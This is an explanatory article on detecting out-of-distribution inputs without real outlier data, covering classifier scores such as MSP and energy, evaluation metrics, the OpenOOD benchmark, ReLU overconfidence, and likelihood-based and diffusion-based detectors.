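# Detecting inputs far from the training data without real outliers: which methods lead and how the claims are judged

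## Background: scores, test sets and the rule against real outliers

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs that are unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. The problem arises mainly with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, because an ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these". A network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles will assign a photograph of woven cloth to one of the ten, often with high confidence. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a food classifier that receives its users' selfies. The classifier should reject them, but by default it labels them as some dish.

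Data is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the same kind of source and the same classes as the training set. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of those classes. New data can differ from the training data through semantic shift, a change in what an image shows, or through covariate shift, a change only in how it looks (blur, drawing style, a different camera). A blurred dog is still a dog, so most researchers in this field count it as ID and want the classifier to handle it. Not everyone follows this convention. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, counts a dog as OOD if its breed is missing from the training photographs. The convention is also awkward in medicine, where *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) treats CT scans of a brain as OOD for a classifier trained on MRI scans, although the patients and the diagnoses are the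 same.

Anomaly detection and open-set recognition have similar aims to OOD detection. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as one group and does not have to tell its classes apart. Open-set recognition shares the goal of OOD detection, to sort the known classes and reject the unknown ones, and differs mainly in its tests, which usually divide the classes of a single dataset into known and unknown. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that OOD detection had completely absorbed open-set recognition in work with models trained jointly on images and text.

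Engineers usually can't list the foreign inputs in advance and train a detector on them. Much of the research is therefore about how well a detector can work without any real examples of what it is supposed to catch.

### From an image to a score

Nearly all image classifiers are neural networks: chains of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. Training adjusts the arithmetic until the final outputs match the labels. The numbers in the inner layers are called features, and the word usually means those in the last layer before the output. In ResNet-50, a standard network for photographs, there are 2,048 of them per image. The output layer takes weighted sums of the features and produces one raw score for each class, the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

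pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network with three classes gives an image the logits 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives 94% cat, 5% dog and 2% horse (after rounding). The exponential makes these percentages so lopsided that a lead of three logits is already enough for near certainty.

A detector computes a score S(x) for how suspicious the input x is, flags x as OOD if S(x) reaches a threshold λ, and otherwise lets it through. This general rule comes from *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the benchmark used to compare most recent detectors. A post-hoc method supplies a new S for a trained classifier without changing the classifier. A training method changes how the classifier learns so that the scores better separate OOD inputs from the rest.

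The simplest S in common use comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They took the maximum softmax probability (MSP), that is, the probability of the winning class, and read a low value as a warning:

MSP(x) = maxₖ pₖ

This can work because a detector only needs the order of the scores. In the paper's experiments, a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise and 92% on images of typeface characters. Those percentages are worthless as estimates of how likely the network is to be right, but real digits mostly got higher values still.

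Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, went back a step and worked from the logits. Their energy score is

E(x) = −T · log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. High energy means suspicious. For the image above, the energy is −log(158.5), or about −5.07. Now take a second image with logits 10, 7 and 6. Its softmax probabilities are exactly the same, 94% cat and so on, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Its energy is −10.07. If the first image is a patch of fabric and the second a real cat, MSP cannot tell them apart and energy can. Liu and colleagues give a real pair of this kind: a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number, with softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, and energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

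The relation between the two scores fits on one line. With T = 1,

log MSP(x) = E(x) + maxₖ zₖ

For ID inputs the energy tends to be low and the largest logit high, so the two terms in this sum partly cancel, and MSP loses information that energy keeps. Liu and colleagues also describe energy as aligned with the probability density of the inputs, which would mean that rare kinds of input should get high energy. That claim is harder to accept, because adding the same constant to every logit of an image changes its energy but leaves its softmax probabilities, and therefore its training loss, unchanged. So ordinary training does not determine the energy. Networks tend to give larger logits to familiar images, but this is an empirical pattern that may not hold for a given foreign input.

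### AUROC and FPR95 on 25 made-up scores

Suppose a detector has scored 20 ID images and 5 OOD images for suspicion, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Images | Suspicion scores |
| --- | --- |
| ID (20) | 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 17, 20, 22, 25, 27, 30, 32, 35, 38, 40, 43, 46, 50, 60, 80 |
| OOD (5) | 28, 55, 70, 85, 90 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. The curve plots hits against false alarms as the threshold moves. The 5 OOD images and 20 ID images form 100 pairs. The OOD image at 28 scores higher than 10 of the ID images, the one at 55 higher than 18, the one at 70 higher than 19, and the last two higher than all 20. The OOD image scores higher in 87 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 87%, compared with 50% for guessing.

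In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein (2023) define FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass. Lower is better. Here 95% means 19 of the 20 ID images, so the threshold sits just above 60 and the detector flags only one ID image, the one at 80. The OOD images at 28 and 55 also pass, and since they are two of the five OOD images, the FPR95 is 40%.

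FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", and its value depends on which class is treated as positive. The definition above treats ID as positive, so a false positive is a foreign input that the detector accepts. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat ID as positive, others treat OOD as positive, and a few don't specify. With OOD as positive, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the example above, catching 95% of the five OOD inputs means catching all five, so the threshold has to drop to 28, which flags 10 of the 20 ID images. The detector's FPR95 on the same images is then 50% instead of 40%.

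Recent papers also differ in how they define FPR95. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class. Gutbrod and colleagues do too, but they fix the 95% on ID data. *What Information Matters?* (2026), on detection in graph data, defines FPR95 as the rate of ID inputs mistaken for OOD. AUROC is safer for comparisons across papers, because flipping every score and swapping the two classes leaves each pairwise comparison unchanged. Fixing FPR95's threshold on ID data does have a practical advantage, since anyone who deploys a detector has ID data and can set the same threshold, whereas setting one to catch 95% of OOD inputs requires knowing what those inputs are.

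Liu and colleagues compared the energy score with MSP on six foreign test sets, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The energy score lowered the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%, a large gain, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.90% to 91.88%. On photographs of textures, it had the better FPR95 (52.79% against 59.28%) but the worse AUROC (85.22% against 88.50%). A score can be better near one threshold and worse over the whole range, so reporting only the more favorable measure can make a modest change look large.

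A detector can also have a good AUROC and still miss many outliers. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a rough scale, which they called debatable, that rates an AUROC of 80% to 90% as good and anything higher as excellent. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, an early post-hoc method that rescales the softmax and slightly alters each input, on a CIFAR-10 network. It reached an AUROC of 89.90% against house numbers, but missed 50.92% of them when the threshold was set to flag 5% of ID images. At the same threshold, it missed only 4.30% of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small object photographs. SNGP, a detector that changes the network's structure and training, missed 14.11% of Tiny ImageNet but only 4.95% of the house numbers, so which of the two is better depends on the kind of outlier.

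They also criticize benchmarks for using AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Two detectors can both reach 100% even if one leaves a wide gap between ID and OOD scores and the other leaves almost none. The second is much harder to use, since a slightly misplaced threshold causes many errors. They propose a measure that averages both kinds of error over all thresholds and so rewards a wide gap. They acknowledge that, unlike AUROC, this measure changes if someone merely rescales the scores.

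### What happens when foreign inputs are rare

A detector's usefulness depends on how common OOD inputs are, which AUROC and FPR95 do not take into account. Suppose a stream of 1,000,000 inputs contains 1,000 OOD inputs that differ clearly from the training data, and a detector flags 5% of ID inputs and 85% of OOD inputs. Its FPR95 would be 15%, less than half the 33.01% that the energy score achieved on CIFAR-10. It would catch 850 OOD inputs but also raise 49,950 false alarms, so only about one in 60 flagged inputs would be OOD.

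To reduce the false alarms to the number of hits, the detector would have to flag only about 0.085% of ID inputs. How many of the 1,000 it would still catch at that threshold is unknown, because FPR95 is measured at a single, very different threshold.

Hendrycks and Gimpel noted early on that AUROC is not ideal when one class is much rarer than the other, and they also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, which is 1.7% in the example above. AUPR depends on how rare OOD inputs are, but a benchmark's AUPR reflects only the mixture in that benchmark. One OpenOOD comparison uses 45,000 ID photographs and 49,000 OOD ones. Few real systems receive more OOD inputs than ID ones, so a good AUPR on that comparison is little evidence of how well a detector would perform on the stream in the example.

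The false-alarm rate can change after deployment. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that a single threshold gives different false-alarm rates for different ID classes, so the overall rate shifts with the mix of ID inputs, even if no OOD inputs arrive. In the stream above, a rise of one percentage point adds 9,990 false alarms, more than ten times the number of hits.

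Even a perfect OOD detector would not catch the classifier's own errors on ID inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) showed this by simulating such a detector with the true labels. The ResNet-50 that Zhang and colleagues use for ImageNet is right on 76.18% of ID photographs, so it would still mislabel nearly one in four of them even with a perfect detector.

### Near, far and the OpenOOD test sets

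Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs differ from it strongly in content and appearance. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, describe near-OOD data as having only a semantic shift and far-OOD data as also having an obvious covariate shift. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) gives CIFAR-100 as near-OOD for a classifier of the related CIFAR-10 photographs, and CIFAR-10 as far-OOD for a classifier of handwritten digits. The same paper argues that even near-OOD test sets are too easy, and adds an "adjacent" kind that overlaps with the training data as much as possible, such as the same face wearing an expression the classifier never learned.

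The results of Zhang and colleagues only partly support the claim in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that far-OOD samples are "very easy to detect". With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the MSP baseline did worse on the far group than on the near one.

Until OpenOOD, nearly every paper chose its own foreign data. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the evaluations in more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern. Some popular choices were also flawed. Resized versions of two image collections contained visible processing artifacts, so a detector could score well by picking those up. OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out these resized sets and specifies four ID datasets, each with its own foreign sets.

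| ID dataset | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | Main network | Training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | ResNet-18 | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | ResNet-18 | 3 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ResNet-18 | 3 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ResNet-50 | 1 |

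CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and trucks, and CIFAR-100 has the same number in a hundred classes. Each serves as a near-OOD set for the other because both come from a larger collection called Tiny Images, so their photographs look similar but show different subjects. The far-OOD sets for CIFAR are handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers photographed from the street (SVHN), close-ups of surfaces (Textures) and scenes (Places365). Two of these four sets consist of digits, so half of the far-OOD result on CIFAR comes from telling digits apart from photographs of objects.

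ImageNet-1K is the standard large collection, with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-200 is a subset with 200 of those classes and takes less compute to use. SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 other categories from ImageNet's larger parent collection, and NINCO has 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues picked by hand. Among the far sets, iNaturalist has photographs of living things, and OpenImage-O has a broad selection from the Open Images collection. It is hard to say what is semantically distant from all 1,000 classes, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet sets by how hard they were for detectors.

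For CIFAR and ImageNet-200, the benchmark uses a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained for 100 passes through the ID training data. Post-hoc methods all use the same trained classifiers, while each training method produces its own. The detector then scores held-out ID images and every foreign set. The software computes an AUROC for each foreign set and averages the results within the near and far groups, weighting each set equally regardless of size. For the CIFAR-10 benchmark, the organizers first removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their classes overlapped with the ID classes.

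On the three smaller benchmarks, the published figure is the mean of three independent training runs, reported with its standard deviation. The first version of OpenOOD used only one run. ImageNet-1K results still do, because post-hoc methods there use a single publicly available pretrained ResNet-50, and repeated training would take a lot of compute. Readers can therefore check whether a half-point lead on CIFAR exceeds the variation between runs, but not on ImageNet-1K, the basis for many claims about recent methods. Zhang and colleagues also tested the post-hoc methods on two transformers, which have a different architecture, and found some methods very sensitive to the change.

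The public site, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has six leaderboards and opened with 40 methods. Four boards match the rows above. The other two test what the organizers call full-spectrum detection. They add blurred, stylized and resampled ImageNet pictures to the ID side, so a detector loses points if it flags a drawing of a dog as out-of-distribution. Every method in the OpenOOD v1.5 paper builds on a classifier, so the ranking doesn't cover models that try to estimate the density of images directly. New methods still use the test sets. For example, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) adopts the same near and far groups.

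### Four meanings of "no real outlier data"

Methods that use real outliers are kept separate because real outliers help so much. The best-known such method, outlier exposure (OE), trains the classifier to be unsure on a set of real foreign images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Liu and colleagues, OE cut the average FPR95 of the softmax score from 51.04% to 8.53%. Their own variant, which uses outliers to widen the energy gap between familiar and foreign images, cut the energy score's FPR95 from 33.01% to 3.32%. Both results were far better than those of any post-hoc method in their comparison.

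The outliers in both cases came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a vast scrape of the web. Liu and colleagues removed every picture that also appears in CIFAR, but the rest probably includes images similar to most of those in the test sets, including scenes and textures. It is therefore hard to know how much of the gain would remain on inputs unlike anything in the scrape. In their survey, Yang and colleagues also warn that results with OE depend heavily on how closely the outliers used in training match the ones that arrive later.

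Many papers therefore advertise that they need no outlier data, and they mean different things by it.

The rule against real outliers most often means that the classifier was trained without any real OOD images. MSP, energy and any other post-hoc score on an ordinary network meet this condition, but OE does not. OpenOOD divides its training methods the same way, into "w/o" and "w/ Outlier Data". For the second group, it supplies official outliers whose classes do not overlap with those in the test sets. The first version of the benchmark allowed this overlap, and Zhang and colleagues admit that it turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

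A stricter version of the rule also bans real outliers from tuning. Many detectors have adjustable settings, such as how strongly to clip a feature or how many neighbours to consult. Several early papers chose these settings using the same OOD images they then tested on. G-ODIN, a 2020 training method, was designed to avoid this, and according to Yang and colleagues its settings are chosen using ID data alone. OpenOOD tunes on validation outliers, which are real OOD images kept separate from the test set. A method can therefore be in the "w/o" group even if real OOD images were used to choose its settings.

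Pretraining raises a different problem. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions from the web, has very likely been trained on pictures of house numbers, fabrics and orchids, so no ordinary photograph is unfamiliar to it. Miyai and colleagues therefore redefine the task for CLIP: an input is OOD if it fits none of the class names the user supplies, regardless of what the model was trained on. This task is reasonable and often the one a user cares about, but it differs from detecting unfamiliar inputs. A CLIP-based detector that "uses no outliers" has usually been trained on them already, without labels, during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues test CLIP and DINOv2, another large pretrained image model, and exempt both in a footnote from the rule of training on ID images only.

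Finally, some methods use synthetic outliers, which are OOD examples made from the training data or with a generative model. Whether to allow them is partly a matter of judgment. OpenOOD puts VOS and NPOS, two methods that create outliers in the network's feature space, in its "w/o" group. This is fair because they derive all their outliers from ID data. The case is less clear when the generator is a large model trained on web data, because the method then relies indirectly on real images from outside the ID data.

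Most leaderboards use the loosest of these rules. On OpenOOD, "without outlier data" means that no real outliers were used to train the classifier. Methods may still use validation outliers for tuning, synthetic outliers, and foundation models pretrained on any data. The medical version by Gutbrod and colleagues also allows tuning on validation outliers, which it keeps separate from the test outliers. Far fewer methods qualify under the strictest combination, which bars real outliers at every stage and synthetic outliers too. MSP and energy at T = 1, on a network trained from scratch, would still qualify because neither has anything to tune, which makes them a fairer baseline for newer methods than their age suggests.

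## Networks and density models that trust very distant inputs

MSP and energy can only work if a network's outputs change in the right direction as inputs become less familiar. Two papers from 2018 show that this need not happen, one for classifiers and one for models that estimate how probable an image is. Far-OOD inputs are therefore not necessarily easy to detect, even though a network should become less certain as inputs get stranger.

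### Confidence along a ray

Most convolutional image classifiers use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Their other operations are weighted sums and, in some layers, maximums. The logits are therefore piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

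Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what this means for distant inputs. Write the logits in region l as f(x) = Vˡx + aˡ, where Vˡ has one row per class. If no Vˡ has two identical rows, then for almost every input x there is a class k such that

exp(fₖ(αx)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(αx)) → 1 as α → ∞

As α increases, αx moves away from the origin along a straight ray, and the network's confidence in some class approaches 100% along almost every such ray.

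The proof relies on the regions being convex, so a ray that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one. There, each logit grows in proportion to α at its own rate. The margin between the class with the highest rate and the others keeps increasing, and softmax turns a large margin into near certainty. The theorem excludes classes with identical rows because their logits would grow at the same rate and could stay tied. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it. The qualifier "almost every" allows for the rare directions in which two different rows give the same rate.

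If a network has one input x > 0 and two classes with logits 2x and x, its confidence in the first class is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 0.73 at x = 1 and above 0.9999 at x = 10. If all the training data lies between 0 and 1, x = 10 gets a higher confidence than any training example. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 only moves the problem to larger inputs, because x = 100 then gets the confidence that x = 10 had before.

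Energy also fails in this example. Low energy is supposed to indicate a familiar input, but energy falls from −2.31 at x = 1 to −20.00 at x = 10. If the logits were −x and −2x instead, the softmax confidences would be the same but energy would rise with x, so an energy threshold would catch the distant input. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique operating on the classifier's output can identify such inputs, which is right for softmax confidence but too strong for scores that use the logits.

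The theorem is about one architecture, not classifiers in general. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose outputs are sums of bumps centered on the training points, approach equal probabilities for all classes as inputs move far from the data.

### The reply that pixels are bounded

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images. To test how much the bounds help, they multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor over 10,000 trials was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits.

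They then clipped the scaled images to the valid range. The CIFAR-10 network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of them. These images are valid but odd, because at a scaling factor of 8.1, about seven in eight pixel values end up at full brightness.

This experiment searched for inputs with high confidence, so it gives little evidence of how often ordinary foreign images get high confidence. On smoothed noise, without this search, the same network had an average confidence of 82.5%, compared with 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images. The AUROC was 82.7% for smoothed noise and 85.0% for house numbers. So confidence drops on distant inputs, but not enough to detect them reliably.

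### Repairs, and the data they need

To reduce overconfidence, Hein and colleagues train the network on artificial noise images. Half are training images with shuffled pixels, half are uniform noise, and all are then smoothed. The simpler method, CEDA, trains the network to assign equal probability to every class on these images. A stronger version, ACET, first alters each noise image to raise the network's confidence as far as possible, then trains on the altered image. Unlike outlier exposure, neither method uses real outliers.

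On CIFAR-10, ACET raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 85.0% to 98.1%. The AUROC fell from 85.6% to 85.2% for CIFAR-100 and from 87.2% to 85.8% for photographs of classrooms. Training on noise evidently did not help with photographs from other datasets that resemble the training set. The theorem still applies to ACET because the network still consists of ReLU layers, but ACET raised the median scaling factor from 8.1 to 45.3.

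Other repairs change how the output layer turns features into probabilities. One is SNGP, a distance-aware detector that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested. According to *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), each training step updates the weights as usual, then limits how far the hidden layers can stretch differences between inputs, then updates a matrix that summarizes the training features. The output layer, an approximate Gaussian process, uses this matrix to compute a variance that is larger for inputs far from the training data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) reports that the final prediction combines this variance with the size of the logit, which reflects the distance to the boundary between classes.

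A Bayesian last layer works similarly but starts from a range of plausible weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that a Gaussian approximation over the weights counters the overconfidence, even when applied only to the last layer.

How well this works depends on how fast the variance grows. For two classes, a standard approximation replaces the logit gap m with m / √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance of the gap. In the example above, m = x. If v = x², the confidence levels off at 83% instead of approaching 100%. If v = 0.01x², it levels off above 99.99%. If v = x³, it falls back to 50%, the desired value for an input unlike anything in the training set.

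Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) point out in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* that a Bayesian ReLU network with finitely many features can still be overconfident far from the training data, because its variance grows only with the square of the distance. Their extension adds infinitely many ReLU features, which makes the variance grow cubically, and it can be applied to a Bayesian network that is already trained. SNGP, the Bayesian last layer and this extension need no outlier data, real or synthetic.

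### House numbers under a model of CIFAR-10

A classifier learns only to tell its classes apart. A seemingly more direct approach is to model the probability density p(x) of the training images and flag a new image if its density is low. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea, which goes back to at least 1994.

Their main model, Glow, is a normalizing flow: an invertible network f that turns an image x into a vector z = f(x) of the same size. Training makes the vectors from real images resemble simple Gaussian noise. The density of an image is then

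log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where the first term is the density of the noise vector and the second corrects for how much f stretches or compresses space around x.

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and computed densities for its test images and for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. They report bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so lower means more probable. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and SVHN images 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the average log₂ density was about 3,300 bits higher for SVHN images. The histograms show that the whole SVHN distribution had shifted, so a few outliers can't explain the result.

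PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and a variational autoencoder, which passes it through a compressed code, gave the same ordering. Averaging five separately trained flows made almost no difference. Images of a single color had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC below 10% when the likelihoods of a flow trained on CIFAR-10 are used to detect images of house numbers. Guessing would give 50%. Flagging high-density inputs instead would fix this pair but fail on the reverse one, because a flow trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 images the higher density.

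### Why simple images get high densities

Lower variance is part of the explanation. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's house numbers vary less around that average, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as Nalisnick and colleagues put it. Using a local approximation and assuming equal means, they showed that the lower variance gives SVHN the higher average density under a simplified flow, whatever the flow's weights. The derivation does not cover the full Glow model, but reducing the contrast of images raised their density, as the explanation predicts.

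In high dimensions, an input can also have high density without being typical of the training data. Suppose each training input consists of 3,072 independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and variance 1, and a foreign source has the same mean but variance 0.5. Even under the exact training density, the foreign inputs have a log density that is higher by 768 on average. The density is highest at the all-zeros input, which the training source practically never produces. Training inputs have squared lengths of around 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78, and the thin shell where nearly all of them lie is called the typical set. Foreign inputs have squared lengths of around 1,536, so they fall outside the typical set, between the shell and the origin.

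The average log density of a source q under a model p can also be written as

−H(q) − KL(q‖p)

The entropy H(q) measures how varied the source is, and the divergence KL(q‖p) measures how badly the model fits it. Simple images have low entropy, which raises their average density and can outweigh a bad fit. Low entropy alone can't explain the results for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, however. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give SVHN's house numbers almost no density, because CIFAR-10 contains none, so the divergence would be enormous. The actual models must therefore spread density over many images unlike their training data.

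The structure of flows suggests how this happens. Glow's coupling layers use some of the values to predict a shift and scale for the rest. Neighboring pixels are similar in almost any natural image, so a layer can predict a lot from local patterns that house numbers share with photographs of animals. Other density models also favor simple images. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) ranks CIFAR-10's own test images by density and finds that the top ones have smooth backgrounds and few fine details, whether the model is a flow, an autoregressive model or a diffusion model.

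### Corrected likelihoods

Likelihood ratios subtract the log density under a background model r, trained for instance on corrupted copies of the training images, from the log density under the main model p. The entropy of a source q then cancels, and its average score becomes KL(q‖r) − KL(q‖p). This score depends on the choice of r, and the correction works only if the main model's advantage over r is larger on ID images than on foreign ones.

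The complexity correction uses an ordinary image compressor in place of the background model. It subtracts the length of the compressed file from −log₂ p(x), so an image no longer scores as familiar just because it is simple. WAIC, another correction, combines several generative models and penalizes images whose estimated densities vary between models.

The typicality test flags densities that are too high as well as too low. For a single image, as *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applies it, the score is

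h(x) = |−log p(x) − H|

where H is the entropy of the model. In the Gaussian example, this separates the two sources almost perfectly, since the foreign inputs are about 20 standard deviations from the expected value. It fails whenever foreign images happen to have ordinary densities.

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compared these scores, except likelihood ratios, on 12 dataset pairs formed from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and the face dataset CelebA.

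| Score (AUROC, %) | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | Mean of 12 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion-model likelihood | 54.5 | 63.5 | 55.8 | 58.4 |
| Complexity correction | 54.0 | 62.5 | 55.2 | 57.6 |
| WAIC | 76.0 | 97.8 | 47.6 | 69.8 |
| Typicality test | 71.4 | 95.7 | 55.8 | 70.1 |

The first dataset in each pair is in-distribution. WAIC and the typicality test somewhat improve detection on the notorious pair, but they perform close to chance on CIFAR-100.

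The complexity correction looks useless here, but it had large effects in other experiments. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, list earlier figures of 9.1% for plain likelihood and 92.1% for the corrected score with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as OOD. With the datasets swapped, the figures were 99.0% and 8.0%. In those experiments, the correction fixed the failure on the first pair but caused a similar failure on the reversed pair.

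A newer approach checks more than the noise vector's density. A vector can have an ordinary length while its entries are correlated in a way that real noise never is. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, test for such irregularities. They find that flows map out-of-distribution (OOD) images to highly atypical noise, and that their test avoids the bias toward simple images. The test needs no OOD data and lets the user set the false-alarm rate in advance.

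### Detecting by removing noise

Diffusion models learn to recover clean images from noisy ones. They generate very good images, but their likelihoods can still be misleading for detecting distant inputs. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 gave SVHN images higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. Many diffusion-based detectors therefore add noise to an image, use the model to remove it, and measure the reconstruction error, which should be larger for images unlike the training data.

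Denoising error can also be lower for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. Suppose the ID data consists of the values −1 and +1, and an OOD input is 0. After heavy noise is added, the two ID values are about equally likely to be the original, so the model's best estimate is close to 0. The error is then almost zero for the OOD input and nearly 1 for both ID values. Javid and colleagues prove a general version for two parallel sheets of data with OOD inputs halfway between them. They split the difference in average error between OOD and ID inputs into a mismatch term, which is never negative, and a term for how much harder the OOD inputs are to denoise. If OOD inputs are much easier to denoise, the difference becomes negative and they are ranked as more typical than the ID inputs.

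The model's uncertainty about the clean image is still informative in this case because it is greatest halfway between the two values. *EigenScore* (2025) measures this uncertainty directly. DUO instead combines reconstruction error with how strongly the model's inner features respond to small changes in the input, and sets all its parameters on ID data. Over the 12 pairs, DUO averaged 89.7%, EigenScore 83.8% and DDPM-OOD, a reconstruction method from 2023, 81.7%. DUO took 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.48 for EigenScore.

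These averages depend heavily on the setup. For DDPM-OOD on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Javid and colleagues report 94.4%, while Rouzoumka and colleagues list an earlier figure of 39.0%. When they ran all detectors on the same pretrained diffusion models with matched noise levels, DDPM-OOD scored about 13%. Their own detector uses a few internal features from a single pass through the model. It averaged 91.6% with the better of two model families, but scored only 66.5% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

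### Against classifier-based detectors

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) reports results for classifier-based detectors on OpenOOD's test sets. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the best of its six baselines reached 89.7% against CIFAR-100 and 94.5% against SVHN. DUO reached 87.6% and 98.6% on the same pairs, so a diffusion detector can compete there without class labels. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, DUO reached 65.7% against CIFAR-10, while the best classifier-based average over the two near-OOD sets was 81.1%. The papers used different models and procedures, so only the large gap is informative.

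Järve and colleagues also prove that low density is the best possible OOD score if foreign inputs are spread evenly over the space. In pixel space, such inputs would look like random noise, unlike images of house numbers. Density also depends on the coordinates, so rescaling an axis unevenly can reverse which of two points has the higher density. Both facts suggest estimating density in a more suitable space, such as the features of a trained network. But if those features do not distinguish foreign inputs from familiar ones, no density model can restore the difference. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this point as part of their case against feature-based detection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

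Ding and colleagues trained a diffusion model on features that a vision transformer extracted from ImageNet-1K photographs. When the model also received class labels, its likelihoods averaged an AUROC of 96.35% on four datasets unlike the training data, about the same as the 96.23% for ViM, a detector that combines features and logits. The setting was favorable because the transformer had been pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21K, which probably includes some of the subjects in those four datasets. With features from a convolutional ResNet-50 variant, the same approach reached 84.12%, against 89.22% for ViM.

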